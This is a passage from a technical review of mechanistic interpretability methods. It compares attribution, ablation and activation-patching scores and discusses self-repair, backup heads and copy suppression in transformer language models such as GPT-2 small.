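where sⱼ is the weight on position j and vⱼ is what the head would copy from there. Using s alone as a score ignores v, and so ignores both the size of the contribution and its sign. It can't separate the name movers in GPT-2 small from the negative name movers, for example.

Heads also often attend to the first token of a text without taking much from it. Chen, van Stein and Plaat (2026), in *Every Component is a Lookup*, checked this in the three name movers by comparing each position's contribution with the head's output. On a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated, the indirect object averaged 0.93 and the start-of-text token 0.08.

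A model's weights can correctly show the general pattern it uses and still give a wrong picture of which inputs matter. Konda (2026), in *Transformers Learn the Mestre-Nagao Heuristic*, trained small two-layer transformers to classify elliptic curves, a type of cubic equation, by whether they have finitely or infinitely many rational solutions (rank 0 or rank 1). The input was a sequence of 128 numbers computed from each curve. The models were about 99% accurate, and one studied closely had learned weights very similar to those in the Mestre-Nagao sum, a known formula that estimates rank from the numbers at prime positions. Across 50 trained models, 198 of the 200 first-layer heads also attended more to prime positions than to composite ones.

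Attention was a poor guide to which primes mattered. Konda took the internal vector at one position from a run on a rank 0 curve, put it into a run on a rank 1 curve, and measured how much of the gap between their logit differences this closed. Position 31 had the largest effect, 0.034, but received less than 0.01 of the attention in the head that Konda tabulated. Position 11 received 0.101, more than any other position listed, but its effect was below 0.01 and outside the top ten. The top ten included three composite positions that received negligible attention.

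The attention and patching results are not fully comparable, because the attention figures come from one head while patching replaces everything at a position. A different head may therefore have read position 31. The effects are also small, and the largest closes only 3.4% of the gap. The result for position 11 is still hard to dismiss, because that position was among the two most attended in every layer.

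### Tracing credit without intervening

Chen and colleagues made their measurements on the name movers while developing UNPACK, a method meant to measure indirect influence without gradients or interventions. UNPACK starts with each component's direct logit attribution and passes it backwards as credit. For an attention head, it divides the credit among the positions the head read from, then among the earlier components that supplied the head's queries, keys and values. For an MLP layer, it divides the credit among the neurons, then among the components that activated them. It repeats these steps until all the credit reaches the input words.

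UNPACK mainly adds a list of signed routes, which direct logit attribution can't provide. On 100 IOI sentences in GPT-2 small, its best version gave the indirect object the most credit 97% of the time, compared with 21% for a version that traced only the keys. UNPACK also recovered three connections that Wang and colleagues had described, including the one through which earlier heads steer the name movers' queries away from the repeated name. But to find them, Chen and colleagues had to filter the results by the type of connection that Wang and colleagues had already reported. Without such a filter, MLP layers and early heads accumulate large totals because so many routes pass through them.

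Chen and colleagues checked the method's basic scores against interventions. In five Pythia models, they removed a component's output from what later layers received and measured how much worse the model predicted ordinary text. Among components in the same layer, the rank correlation between score and damage averaged 0.86 to 0.96 for influence on MLP layers and 0.72 to 0.86 for influence on attention. These good results validate the measured strength of single links, but not the credit assigned to long routes.

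When positive and negative contributions nearly cancel, dividing credit in proportion produces enormous shares, so Chen and colleagues cap them. In a test without the cap, the indirect object received more credit than the second mention of the repeated name in only half of the ten sentences. UNPACK describes only what the model did on a given input, so it can't detect a backup that was dormant on that input.

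### Which score to take first

Direct logit attribution is the best starting point for a component that writes at the last position. It takes little compute and gives a signed score. It also measures one well-defined quantity, so if it differs from the ablation score, the ablation changed either the outputs of later components or σ. When a gradient score differs from the ablation score, the cause may only be approximation error.

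A gradient can also hide cases of redundancy. The table shows each score for component A in the earlier toy cases, with signs set so that a positive score means A helps. The sudden backup stays at 0 for small changes in A, while the proportional backup always writes 2 − a.

| Case | Direct logit attribution | Gradient score | Ablation score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Additive | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Sudden backup | 2 | 2 | 0 |
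| Proportional backup | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Erasure | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Saturation | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If a backup compensates in proportion to changes in A's output, or a later component erases what A wrote, the gradient already includes that opposing response. The gradient and ablation scores are then both 0, and A appears to contribute nothing. This could easily happen in the IOI circuit, where Ahmad and colleagues found later heads that responded almost in proportion to the name movers.

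Direct logit attribution does not work for components that act at earlier positions or only through other components. GPT-2 small has few enough heads and MLP layers that an analyst can skip the estimates and ablate each one. In larger models, or when the units are neurons, attribution patching is a sensible way to choose which ones to actually patch. Kramár and colleagues recommend AtP\* for a single pair of sentences. For many pairs, they would keep only the softmax correction for attention and use the uncorrected score for neurons. They are less confident about gradients for whole layers, where each change is larger and the linear approximation is less reliable, and suggest ordinary patching there. Attention weights are best used to describe where a head reads from, after an analyst has used another score to establish that the head is worth studying.

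## Measuring what changes when a component is removed

To ablate a component, a researcher replaces its output with another value, because later layers still need an input. The choice of value can greatly change the component's ablation score.

### Choosing the replacement value

Over any set of sentences, a head's output on one sentence splits into two parts:

output = average + variation

A component's output on a sentence is its average over a set of sentences plus the variation that sentence adds. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025), a paper on attention heads in reasoning models, uses this split to explain why ablation methods measure different kinds of importance. Zero ablation removes both parts, while mean ablation removes only the variation.

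Suppose a head contributes 1.5 to the logit difference on average and 2.0 on the sentence being tested, and no later component responds to it. Zero ablation then lowers the logit difference by 2.0, and mean ablation lowers it by 0.5. If the head contributed exactly 1.5 on every sentence, zero ablation would lower the logit difference by 1.5 and mean ablation would leave it unchanged. Such a head affects the output but carries no information about which sentence the model was given.

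Researchers also replace the component's output with its output on another input. In resample ablation, they pick that input at random. In counterfactual ablation, they choose one that differs only in the information under study, such as the same sentence with other names. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) introduces optimal ablation, which uses gradient descent to find the constant replacement that disturbs the model's predictions least.

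| Method | Replacement | What it removes | What it leaves or adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | Zeros | Average and variation | Nothing |
| Mean | Average over a set of inputs | Variation within the set | Everything the inputs in the set share |
| Resample | Output on a random input | Variation | The other input's variation |
| Counterfactual | Output on a matching input | Only what differs between the two inputs | Whatever the two inputs share, plus the other input's answer |
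| Optimal | The least damaging constant | Variation | A constant that the component may never produce itself |

### Deletion and spoofing

Li and Janson distinguish two ways a replacement can do damage: deletion, which removes information the model needed, and spoofing, which inserts false information. Spoofing makes the model treat the input as a different one or gives later layers contradictory signals.

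In their example, a model has two possible inputs, each with its own correct label, and relies on one component to tell them apart. If the component's information is missing, the model should give each label a probability of 0.5, for a loss of about 0.69. If a researcher instead replaces the component's output with its output on the other input, the model gives the wrong label a probability of 1 and the loss is infinite. The original information is gone in both cases, so the additional loss comes from spoofing.

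Optimal ablation replaces a component's output with the constant that does the least damage. Any replacement that doesn't depend on the current input deletes everything the component conveyed about that input, so deletion can't explain why some of these replacements do more damage than others. The least damaging constant therefore gives the cleanest measure of deletion, though Li and Janson accept that some spoofing may remain, because every possible value may convey something to later layers.

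They compared the methods on the IOI task, ablating each attention head and MLP layer in GPT-2 small separately. They measured damage as the KL divergence between the model's predictions before and after ablation, which is 0 when the two are identical.

| Method | Mean damage | Optimal ablation's damage as a share of this method's, median component | Rank correlation with counterfactual ablation |
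|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.0584 | 11.1% | 0.590 |
| Resample | 0.0559 | 17.7% | 0.828 |
| Mean, over IOI sentences | 0.0405 | 33.0% | 0.825 |
| Mean, over counterfactual sentences | 0.0412 | 31.7% | 0.833 |
| Counterfactual | 0.0296 | 88.9% | 1 |
| Optimal | 0.0035 | 100% | 0.907 |

For the median component, optimal ablation does about a ninth of the damage that zero ablation does. Optimal ablation's ranking of the components is also the closest to counterfactual ablation's, and zero ablation's is the furthest from it. This is only modest support for optimal ablation, since counterfactual ablation can spoof the model too. Optimal and counterfactual ablation nearly agree on the median component but differ more than eightfold in mean damage, so a few components must account for most of the gap.

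The choice of ablation method also affects how good a whole circuit appears. Li and Janson ablated everything outside the IOI circuit that Wang and colleagues had found by hand, and did the same for circuits found by an optimiser. Under the older methods, the damage was 84–85% lower for smaller optimised circuits than for the hand-built one. Under optimal ablation, it was only 29% lower for the best circuit of the same size, which makes the hand-built circuit look much closer to the best available.

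Optimal ablation takes more computation because the researcher has to train the constants. The best constants also depend on which other components are removed, so a search for redundant components would need new constants for every set of components removed together.

### Replacements that the model never encounters

A common objection to replacing a component's output with zero or an average is that the model may never produce such values in normal use. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023) cite this objection in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* and prefer to use the component's output on another input, which is a value the model has produced.

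Li and Janson reply that the values inside a network nearly determine one another, so almost any replacement creates a combination that would not occur naturally. For example, a name mover's output from another sentence is ordinary on its own, but it conflicts with the other information in the residual stream about who is in the current sentence. It matters whether the combination gives later layers false information, and a familiar value can do that as easily as an unfamiliar one.

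A model can learn to treat zeros as neutral if it is trained with dropout, which sets random parts of the network to zero at each step. But dropout also encourages the model to spread the same work over several components, as Li and Janson point out, so it would make zero ablation more accurate by making the model more redundant.

### How far the methods disagree in practice

Some comparisons find almost no difference between zero and mean ablation. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) removed the five heads in Llama-3.1-8B that mattered most for GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Performance fell by 40.6% under zero ablation and 36.3% under mean ablation. The standard deviations across random subsets of the data were about 6 points, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

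Li and Subramani also found that zero and mean ablation agreed closely when they removed whole circuits of heads and MLP layers from five models. The accuracy drops under the two methods had correlations of 0.90 to 0.97, depending on how strict the definition of a circuit was. For circuits of individual neurons, the correlation fell as low as 0.80. These results are reassuring for large sets of components, but they provide little evidence about a single head with a small effect.

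Correlations varied much more between models in *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025), which ablated the 1% of units most associated with each of several grammatical patterns. The drops from zero and mean ablation had correlations of 0.988 to 0.999 in five models, but only 0.766 in Gemma and 0.541 in GPT-2. In the five models with high correlations, average activations were at most on the order of 0.0001. The paper used a single average over all units and layers, so mean ablation in those models was practically the same as zero ablation. GPT-2's averages are often far from zero, so the choice between zero and mean ablation matters more for the IOI circuit than it did in those five models.

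A May 2026 experiment on Gemma-2-2B found that the choice could even reverse a conclusion. It used a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that represents the residual stream as a combination of a few active "features" out of thousands. One feature in layer 12 became active when a word appeared for the second time. The experiment measured how this feature's activity changed when individual heads in that layer were ablated on sequences containing a repeated word.

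| Head | Change with zeros | Change with the head's average |
|---|---|---|
| 12.3 | −57% | +7% |
| 12.0 | −19% | +4% |
| 12.6 | −12% | +1% |
| 12.2 | about 0% | +14% |

Head 12.3 appears to drive the feature when head outputs are replaced with zeros, but no head appears to when they are replaced with their averages. The effect sizes come from a single run, although the overall pattern held when the autoencoder was retrained twice from different random starts. Removing head 12.6 reduced a different feature by about 30% with either method.

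The published comparison doesn't show that zero ablation was wrong about head 12.3. Mean ablation replaced the head's output with its average over the same repeat-containing sequences used for testing. If the head writes roughly the same signal whenever a word repeats, that average contains the signal, and mean ablation leaves it in place. Using an average over sequences without repeats would remove it. But the feature may instead depend on a constant part of the head's output unrelated to repetition, and the comparison can't distinguish between these explanations.

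The same problem arises on the IOI task, where every sentence contains a repeated name. Wang and colleagues averaged over sentences with three unrelated names so that the replacement would not signal a repeated name. A mean ablation score is hard to interpret without knowing which inputs were averaged.

Zero ablation removes more than mean ablation, so a near-zero score under it is usually more convincing evidence that a component is dispensable. A large score under zero ablation is harder to interpret, because removing a constant or spoofing a later layer could produce it. *Thinking Sparks!* chose zero ablation as a deliberately aggressive test, partly because the mean ablations it tried barely distinguished between groups of heads. It treats a large drop only as evidence that the model needs those heads when they are otherwise intact, not as an accurate measure of what they normally do.

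### Noising and denoising

When the replacement output comes from another input, the experiment can run in either direction. Noising runs the model on the clean sentence and inserts the component's output from the corrupted one. Denoising runs the model on the corrupted sentence and inserts the component's output from the clean one.

Let Y be the logit difference, always measured with respect to the clean sentence's answer. Y(clean, component corrupted) is its value on the clean sentence after noising, and Y(corrupted, component clean) is its value on the corrupted sentence after denoising. Then:

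```
noising effect   = Y(clean) - Y(clean, component corrupted)
denoising effect = Y(corrupted, component clean) - Y(corrupted)
```

Later components recompute in both experiments, so both are total effects. It is tempting to treat them as two estimates of one number, but Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, prove that they differ by an interaction:

```
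noising effect = denoising effect + interaction

interaction = Y(clean) - Y(corrupted, component clean)
              - Y(clean, component corrupted) + Y(corrupted)
```

This follows because subtracting the denoising effect from the noising effect leaves exactly those four terms. The interaction measures how much the component's effect depends on whether the rest of the model is processing the clean or the corrupted sentence. The component matters more in the clean run if the interaction is positive and less if it is negative.

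The saturation case gives a negative interaction if A and B each supply 2 on the clean sentence and 0 on the corrupted one:

L = 1 + min(a + b, 2)

The logit difference is 3 on the clean sentence and 1 on the corrupted one. Restoring A in the corrupted run raises the difference to 3, so the denoising effect is 2. Corrupting A in the clean run leaves the difference at 3, because B still supplies enough, so the noising effect is 0. The interaction is 3 − 3 − 3 + 1 = −2.

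Now suppose instead that the part they feed needs both inputs and passes on only the smaller one:

L = 1 + min(a, b)

The clean and corrupted values are again 3 and 1. Restoring A alone changes nothing because B is still 0, so the denoising effect is 0. Corrupting A alone removes the whole contribution, so the noising effect is 2 and the interaction is 3 − 1 − 1 + 1 = +2.

*How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) describes components that can substitute for each other as inputs to an OR circuit, and components that are all required as inputs to an AND circuit. Noising one component at a time misses the inputs to an OR, and denoising one at a time misses the inputs to an AND. Most circuit research uses noising by default, so it is more likely to miss components that have an active substitute.

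Backups are harder to classify because sudden and proportional ones give different results. Suppose B can compute a value from the input, which is 2 on the clean sentence and 0 on the corrupted one. A sudden backup writes this value whenever A's output differs from it, and a proportional backup writes this value minus A's output.

| Case | Denoising effect of A | Noising effect of A | Interaction |
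|---|---|---|---|
| Additive | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Saturation (OR) | 2 | 0 | −2 |
| Both needed (AND) | 0 | 2 | +2 |
| Sudden backup | 2 | 0 | −2 |
| Proportional backup | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Erasure | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Denoising reveals A's contribution when the backup is sudden. When the backup is proportional, restoring A in the corrupted run makes B write −2, which cancels A's contribution, so patching A has no effect in either direction. The same happens when a later component erases A. An interaction of zero therefore does not prove that nothing compensates for A. Direct logit attribution would still give A a score of 2 in both cases, so an analyst who patches in both directions also needs the attribution score.

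### How differently the two effects rank components

Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured both effects for every attention head on five tasks. They patched each head directly instead of using gradient estimates, so approximation error can't explain the differences. The table gives the rank correlation between the two effects in GPT-2 small, where 1 would mean that the heads rank in the same order on both.

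| Task | How the corrupted sentence differs | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Subject–verb agreement | One word changes between singular and plural | 0.996 |
| IOI | The two names swap places | 0.919 |
| Greater-than | The starting year ends in 01 | 0.513 |
| IOI | Unrelated names replace the original ones | 0.509 |

In the greater-than task, the model completes a sentence such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" and should prefer endings above 32. A gender bias task had a correlation of 0.603, between those of the other tasks.

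The correlation between the two effects was even weaker in larger models, falling to 0.15 in GPT-2 medium for IOI with unrelated names and to 0.10 in GPT-2 XL for greater-than. These figures give every head equal weight, including the many that hardly affect the task, so some of the disagreement may come from how those heads are ordered. But important heads also rank differently on the two effects. In GPT-2 small, the name mover that ranks first by denoising effect ranks only twelfth by noising effect.

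### Why similar sentences hide the interaction

Vaidyanathan and colleagues show that the size of the interaction depends on three things: how far the component's output moves between the two sentences, how far the rest of the residual stream moves, and how curved the later computation is. As a formula:

interaction = δ_Mᵀ · H · δ_B

Here δ_M is the change in the component's output and δ_B is the change in everything else in the stream at that point. H is the matrix of second derivatives of the logit difference, averaged over the region between the four runs. If the later computation is linear, H is zero, so the interaction is also zero no matter how different the sentences are. The proportional backup and the eraser had no interaction in the toy cases because both respond linearly.

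As a simple example of a curved function, suppose the logit difference is the product of a, from the component, and b, from the rest of the model. Both are 3 on the clean sentence. If both are 1 on the corrupted sentence, the noising effect is 9 − 3 = 6 and the denoising effect is 3 − 1 = 2, so the interaction is 4. If the corrupted sentence is more similar to the clean one and both are 2, the noising effect is 9 − 6 = 3 and the denoising effect is 6 − 4 = 2, so the interaction is 1. Halving the distance between the clean and corrupted values of both a and b cuts the interaction to a quarter.

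The relevant distance is between the model's internal values, which the number of altered words indicates only roughly. In the greater-than task, only two digits of a year change, but the two effects still rank the heads quite differently.

Using very similar sentences would avoid most of the interaction but test less of the circuit. When the two names in an IOI sentence swap places, one name still occurs twice. Heads that only detect the repetition can produce nearly the same output in both versions, in which case patching them changes little. If the corrupted sentence uses unrelated names instead, no name is repeated, so these heads have a measurable noising effect. Their denoising effects remain close to zero because restoring one of them does not help while the others are still corrupted.

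Compiled models hide the interaction for a different reason. Tracr turns a short program into the weights of a transformer, so researchers already know the model's mechanism and can use it to check whether a method for finding circuits gets the right answer. Tracr stores each program variable in its own part of the residual stream, and each operation reads only the variables it needs. Patching one component therefore changes the output by the same amount whatever the rest of the stream contains, unless some operation combines that component's output with another variable that also changed.

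Vaidyanathan and colleagues tested the 129 Tracr programs in the InterpBench collection. In 99 of them, the interaction was below 0.00001 for every component and every pair of inputs. In the other 30, it was zero in nearly half of the cases where patching a component changed the output. A method can therefore perform perfectly on most of these models without being tested on the kind of redundancy that makes noising and denoising give different results.

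The interaction formula also needs a real corrupted input. Mean ablation inserts a value that no single sentence produces, so it has no matching corrupted run in which to measure a denoising effect. An analyst who wants to measure both effects has to replace the component's value with its value on another sentence.

### Ablating the wrong thing

Huang examined a more basic source of error, ablation code that does not remove the intended head. Researchers usually intervene with a hook, a function that reads or overwrites values at a chosen point while the model runs. In GPT-2, the model joins the separate outputs of a layer's heads end to end in one vector. It then multiplies this vector by an output matrix, which mixes the heads' outputs, and adds the result to the residual stream.

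Suppose a layer has two heads whose outputs are the single numbers 3 and 1, and the output matrix produces their sum and their difference, (4, 2). Zeroing the first head before the matrix gives (1, −1), which is what the layer would produce without that head. Zeroing the first entry after the matrix gives (0, 2), which removes both heads' contributions to the sum but keeps their contributions to the difference.

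Huang found the second version in existing code that nobody had checked, and compared it with the correct one on all 144 heads of GPT-2 small. The two sets of scores had a correlation of 0.057, and their top five heads did not overlap. In DistilGPT2, a smaller model from the same family, the correlation was 0.001 and the top five again did not overlap. A short test can catch the mistake by checking that, after the hook runs, the chosen head's slice of the matrix's input is zero and every other entry is unchanged.

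This kind of error could easily lead an analyst to call an important head epiphenomenal. The faulty hook still changes the model's output, so the result doesn't look obviously wrong.

### Floors and ceilings

Huang's main task was a simple test of copying. The prompt contains four random words, a full stop and then the first three words again, and the model has to produce the fourth. GPT-2 small succeeded on 99.5% of 200 examples. For comparison, Huang also tested the model on 200 small addition problems, and it got none right.

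On both tasks, accuracy is a poor measure of an ablation's effect. On addition, accuracy is already zero, so no ablation can lower it. On copying, it falls only if the ablation changes which word the model ranks first. Removing a head could make the model much less confident without causing any errors, and the measured change in accuracy would then be 0.

Huang therefore used the log-probability of the correct answer, which can change even when the top-ranked word doesn't. On the copying task it averaged −0.83, or a typical probability of about 0.44. Removing one of the five most important heads lowered it by 0.41 on average, which would reduce that probability to about 0.29. The logit difference also varies continuously, so it has the same advantage over accuracy.

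A ceiling on accuracy is particularly misleading when looking for redundancy. A component with no substitute may appear dispensable only because the correct answer was likely enough to remain the top prediction without it. Removing several such components together would then lower accuracy, which looks exactly like redundancy even if their effects on the log-probability are just additive.

### Comparing with random components

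Removing almost any component from a model does some damage, so a drop in performance means little unless it is compared with the drop from removing random components. In *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models*, removing the five heads that mattered most for GSM8K lowered performance by 40.6%, compared with 6.0% for five random heads. The gap was much smaller for grammar in *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*, where mean ablation of the top-ranked units lowered performance by 7.9%, compared with 5.8% for random units.

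The random set should also resemble the chosen one. Li and Subramani compare each circuit with a random set that has the same numbers of heads and MLP layers, because removing an MLP layer is likely to do more damage than removing a head. Huang forms the random set by replacing each chosen head with another from the same layer.

Huang also chose the heads on half of the 200 copying examples and tested them on the other half. Some of the five highest scores out of 144 will be high partly by luck, and testing on the same examples would count that luck as an effect. The heads ranked in nearly the same order on both halves, with a rank correlation of 0.974.

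| GPT-2 small, 100 test examples | Average drop in log-probability per head | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Five chosen heads | 0.412 | 0.353 to 0.474 |
| Five random heads, 1,000 draws | 0.029 | −0.033 to 0.113 |
| Five heads from matching layers, 1,000 draws | 0.051 | 0.001 to 0.098 |

The range for the chosen heads is a 95% confidence interval, and the ranges for the comparisons cover the middle 90% of draws. None of the random draws reached 0.412, which gives a p-value of 0.001, the smallest that 1,000 draws can produce.

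It was less clear whether the five heads matter for copying in particular. Huang subtracted each head's effect on addition from its effect on copying, and the chosen heads averaged 0.139, compared with 0.011 for random ones (p = 0.078). In a larger run with 500 examples per task, the difference fell to 0.056 (p = 0.274). On DistilGPT2, the chosen heads passed this test (p = 0.001). Addition is also an awkward comparison because the model can't do it, so a change in an answer's log-probability may have little to do with arithmetic.

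Four of the five chosen heads in GPT-2 small are in the first two layers, where almost everything later in the model can depend on them. Huang used only zero ablation and acknowledges that some of the effect may come from giving the model a value that never occurred in training. Random controls don't rule this out, because a head with an unusually large average output could do far more damage than a random head when set to zero, even if its output never varied with the words the model had to copy.

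## Comparing the two scores and checking for compensation

An analyst who has both scores for every component can plot the direct effect on the horizontal axis and the drop on ablation on the vertical axis. If nothing later in the model responds to a component's removal, the two scores match and the component lies on the line of equality. For each component far from this line, the analyst repeats the ablation and recomputes the direct effect of every later component to see which effects changed.

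### The comparison plot

The table shows how to read the plot for a component with a positive direct effect. For a negative one, the positions are mirrored.

| Where the component lies | What happened after its removal |
|---|---|
| Above the line | Later components got worse because they had relied on its output |
| On the line | Nothing responded, or the responses cancelled out |
| Between the line and the horizontal axis | Later changes made up part of the loss |
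| On the horizontal axis | Later changes made up the whole loss |
| Below the horizontal axis | Later changes more than made up the loss, so the answer improved |

The vertical distance from the line is what Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, call self-repair:

self-repair = change in the logit − change in the head's direct effect

In their example, a head has a direct effect of 0.5, and ablating it lowers the logit of the correct next token by only 0.2. Self-repair is then −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. The same formula works for the logit difference.

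The formula uses the change in the head's direct effect because the replacement output may have a direct effect too. That effect is usually close to 0 when the replacement is zeros or the head's output on a random input. But suppose an analyst of the IOI task replaces a name mover's output with its output on the same sentence with the names swapped. The direct effect could go from 2.0 to −2.0, a change of 4.0. A drop of 3.0 would then mean that later components had compensated for 1.0, even though the point would lie above the line if the analyst plotted the original direct effect of 2.0 instead of the change.

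The distance from the line has this meaning only if the attribution score is projection. Other pairs of scores can disagree even when no component has responded to the ablation. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) constructs cases with two or more carriers of the same signal, in which patching any one carrier flips the model's decision but ablating any one does not. These cases contain no repair mechanism, although their scores look like self-repair.

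### Finding what changed

McGrath and colleagues find where the model compensates for an ablated layer by computing every layer's direct effect twice, in the intact model and after the ablation. The direct effects of earlier layers can't change because those layers run before the ablated one, whose own direct effect falls to about zero. The compensation is the sum of the changes in the later layers' direct effects.

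Here is an invented example with three components, in which A is the ablated one:

| Component | Direct effect, intact model | Direct effect after removing A | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0 | 0 | −2.0 |
| B | 0.1 | 0.9 | +0.8 |
| E | −0.6 | −0.2 | +0.4 |

B and E together offset 1.2 of A's direct effect of 2.0, so the logit difference falls by 0.8 if σ stays fixed. If σ also shrinks and that adds 0.2, the measured drop is 0.6. The plot would show only the direct effect of 2.0 and the drop of 0.6. The table also shows that B started to contribute, whereas E only subtracted less than before.

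### The Hydra experiments

McGrath and colleagues made this comparison for every attention and MLP layer in a 7-billion-parameter model from DeepMind's Chinchilla family. They used 1,209 prompts from Counterfact, a dataset of factual statements. One prompt is "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of". They ablated each layer by replacing its output with its output on a different prompt. Because the effects of single replacements varied widely, they averaged the effects of 15 replacements for each ablation.

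The attribution score exceeded the ablation score for most prompts and layers, the opposite of what McGrath and colleagues had expected. The two scores also correlated poorly except in the late layers, where few layers remain that could respond to an ablation. The paper plots both results by layer but doesn't state the values.

McGrath et al. recomputed the direct effects after ablating a layer in a few examples and found two kinds of response. When they ablated attention layer 18, for instance, attention layer 20 contributed much more than before, while the other attention layers hardly changed. They named this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grows new heads when one is cut off. The second response was in several MLP layers, which had been lowering the logit of the top answer and now lowered it less.

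Across the whole dataset, the compensation was predictable but incomplete. In the middle attention layers, the two responses together restored the roughly 70% mentioned earlier. Regressing compensation on direct effect gave a slope below 1 at every layer past 13, so ablating these layers still did some damage. The fit was closest at layer 23 of 32, where compensation explained 92% of the variance in the change between the intact and ablated models.

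Almost all of the response at layer 23 came from MLP layers that subtracted less, so that 92% is not evidence that other heads take over. Attention layers contributed considerably more when an early layer was ablated. The experiment also ablated and measured whole layers, so it can't show which heads within a layer responded.

Wang and colleagues suggested that dropout might explain the backup heads in GPT-2 small. Chinchilla showed self-repair even though it was trained without dropout, but dropout may still encourage backups in models that use it.

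### Single heads on ordinary text

Rushing and Nanda tested whether self-repair also occurs when only one head is removed and the text is not from a specially designed task. They ablated heads one at a time in Pythia, GPT-2 and Llama models, usually on a million tokens of general text, replacing each head's output with its output on unrelated text. Most heads have a sizeable direct effect on only a few tokens, so for many measurements they kept only the 2% of tokens where the head's direct effect was highest.

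Many heads in the later layers of every model fell between the line and the axis. Ablating them still caused a small but noticeable drop, so the repair was incomplete on average. In Pythia-1B, even heads in the last layer showed some repair, although only the final normalisation comes after them because attention and MLP layers run in parallel in that model.

Self-repair varies widely around the averages. On individual tokens, the same head might get almost no repair, or so much that removing it improved the prediction. Some heads had large direct effects that hardly correlated with the drop. Rushing and Nanda conclude that self-repair is unlikely to have a single clear explanation, and that a rule such as "later layers restore 70%" does not hold for individual heads.

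They are less worried about the effect on circuit discovery. A few components matter far more than the rest, so an ablation score that is too low by a large fraction will usually still identify them. This is reasonable for finding the main components of a circuit, but less helpful for finding redundant ones, because ablation is most likely to miss the components whose loss the model repairs most completely.

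### Rescaling by the final normalisation

Removing a head usually lowers σ, because the head's output tends to point in a similar direction to the rest of the stream, and the lower σ amplifies everything that remains. Rushing and Nanda derive the effect for a head with nothing after it except the normalisation:

change in logit = (σ/σ′ − 1) × original logit + (σ/σ′) × change in direct effect

Here σ is the scale before the ablation and σ′ the scale after it. Suppose the original logit is 10, the head's direct effect is 1, and σ/σ′ is 1.02. The logit changes by 0.2 − 1.02 = −0.82 instead of −1, so the 2% change in scale repairs 0.18 of the loss.

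In the last layer of Pythia-160M, replacing one head's output with its output on other text shrank the scale on 91% of the selected tokens. Replacing it with the head's average output shrank the scale on 99% of them, and replacing it with zeros did so on all of them. Zero-ablating another head in that layer sometimes raised the logit of the right answer, even though the head had been contributing to that logit.

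Rushing and Nanda estimate the normalisation's share at around 30%, but this figure is hard to interpret. They divided the repair from rescaling by the head's direct effect on each token, clipped the results to between 0% and 100%, and averaged them over the selected tokens. The figure is therefore a share of the direct effect, although they also describe it as a share of self-repair. Without clipping, a few extreme values dominate the average. They suggest the figure could even mean that rescaling exceeds the head's whole direct effect in 30% of cases, and they advise treating it as a sign that the mechanism exists.

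Rescaling also matters less when the score is a logit difference. If we replace the logit of 10 with 3.56, GPT-2 small's average logit difference on IOI sentences, the same 2% adds only 0.07. This may partly explain why later papers find a smaller role for rescaling. Ahmad and colleagues, who scored models on the gap between "true" and "false" answers, attribute at most 4.5% of the responses they checked to renormalisation.

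### Neurons that erase less

MLP neurons can act like the eraser in the toy case, but they cancel only part of what an earlier head wrote. In Rushing and Nanda's example, a head adds x to a logit, which causes a later component to add −0.7x, for a net 0.3x. Removing the head also removes the −0.7x, so the logit falls by 0.3x instead of x, and the difference of 0.7x counts as self-repair. They call this anti-erasure.

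Removing the head triggers a repair only if the later component is responding to the head. If some earlier component causes both the head's x and the later component's −0.7x, the −0.7x stays in place when the head is removed.

Rushing and Nanda found that a few neurons in the final MLP layers of four models often produced much of the repair. When they ablated one head in layer 30 of Llama-7B, the most responsive of the final MLP layer's 11,008 neurons restored at least 10% of the head's direct effect in over 40% of the cases they selected. Many of the most responsive neurons had been lowering the right answer's logit before the ablation, as anti-erasure predicts.

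They chose not to state what share of the repair these neurons account for, because small changes to the experiment could alter it. About 40% of the neurons in the layer also change slightly, in directions that largely cancel out, so the top few can together contribute more than the layer's total repair. The responsible neurons also differ between texts. For one head in Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten most responsive on more than 16% of the tokens studied.

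### Heads that suppress copied words

Attention heads can also erase. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy et al., 2023) explains how this works in head 10.7 of GPT-2 small, one of the negative name movers in the IOI circuit. In the text "All's fair in love and", earlier components predict "love" again because it has already appeared. Head 10.7 reads this prediction from the residual stream, attends to the earlier "love", and lowers that word's logit, which makes the correct word, "war", more likely.

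The head's weights fit this account. For 95.7% of the vocabulary, predicting a token draws the head's attention to that token more than to any other. For 84.7%, attending to a token puts that token among the ten whose logits the head lowers most. When McDougall and colleagues removed everything the head does except these two steps, the head kept 76.9% of its effect on ordinary web text.

On an IOI sentence, the name movers predict "Mary", so head 10.7 attends to "Mary" and lowers its logit. Removing the name movers weakens that prediction, which leaves the head less to suppress. McDougall and colleagues checked this by replacing the name movers' input to the two negative heads with values from other sentences. The heads then attended almost equally to both names.

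They also measured how much of the repair this explains. For each later head, they divided the change in its direct effect after the ablation by the sum of these changes over all the later heads. The two negative heads accounted for 39%.

### Heads that take over

Most of the remaining repair on IOI came from heads that had contributed little in the intact model and began to favour the correct name after the ablation. These backup heads respond to the name movers in the opposite way to head 10.7, attending less to "Mary" when the name movers copy it. Removing the name movers therefore makes the backup heads attend to "Mary" more, and because they copy what they attend to, the logit for "Mary" rises.

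When Gong and colleagues removed the name movers, the direct effect of one such head rose from 0.07 to 0.21, while that of a randomly chosen head stayed near zero. The head's attention pattern in the intact model already marked it as a possible name mover, with 0.29 of its attention on the correct name.

It is less clear what suppresses the backup heads. Head 10.7 responds to the direction in the name movers' output that predicts "Mary", but most backup heads hardly changed when McDougall and colleagues removed that direction. Some other part of the output must be controlling them, and the paper doesn't identify it.

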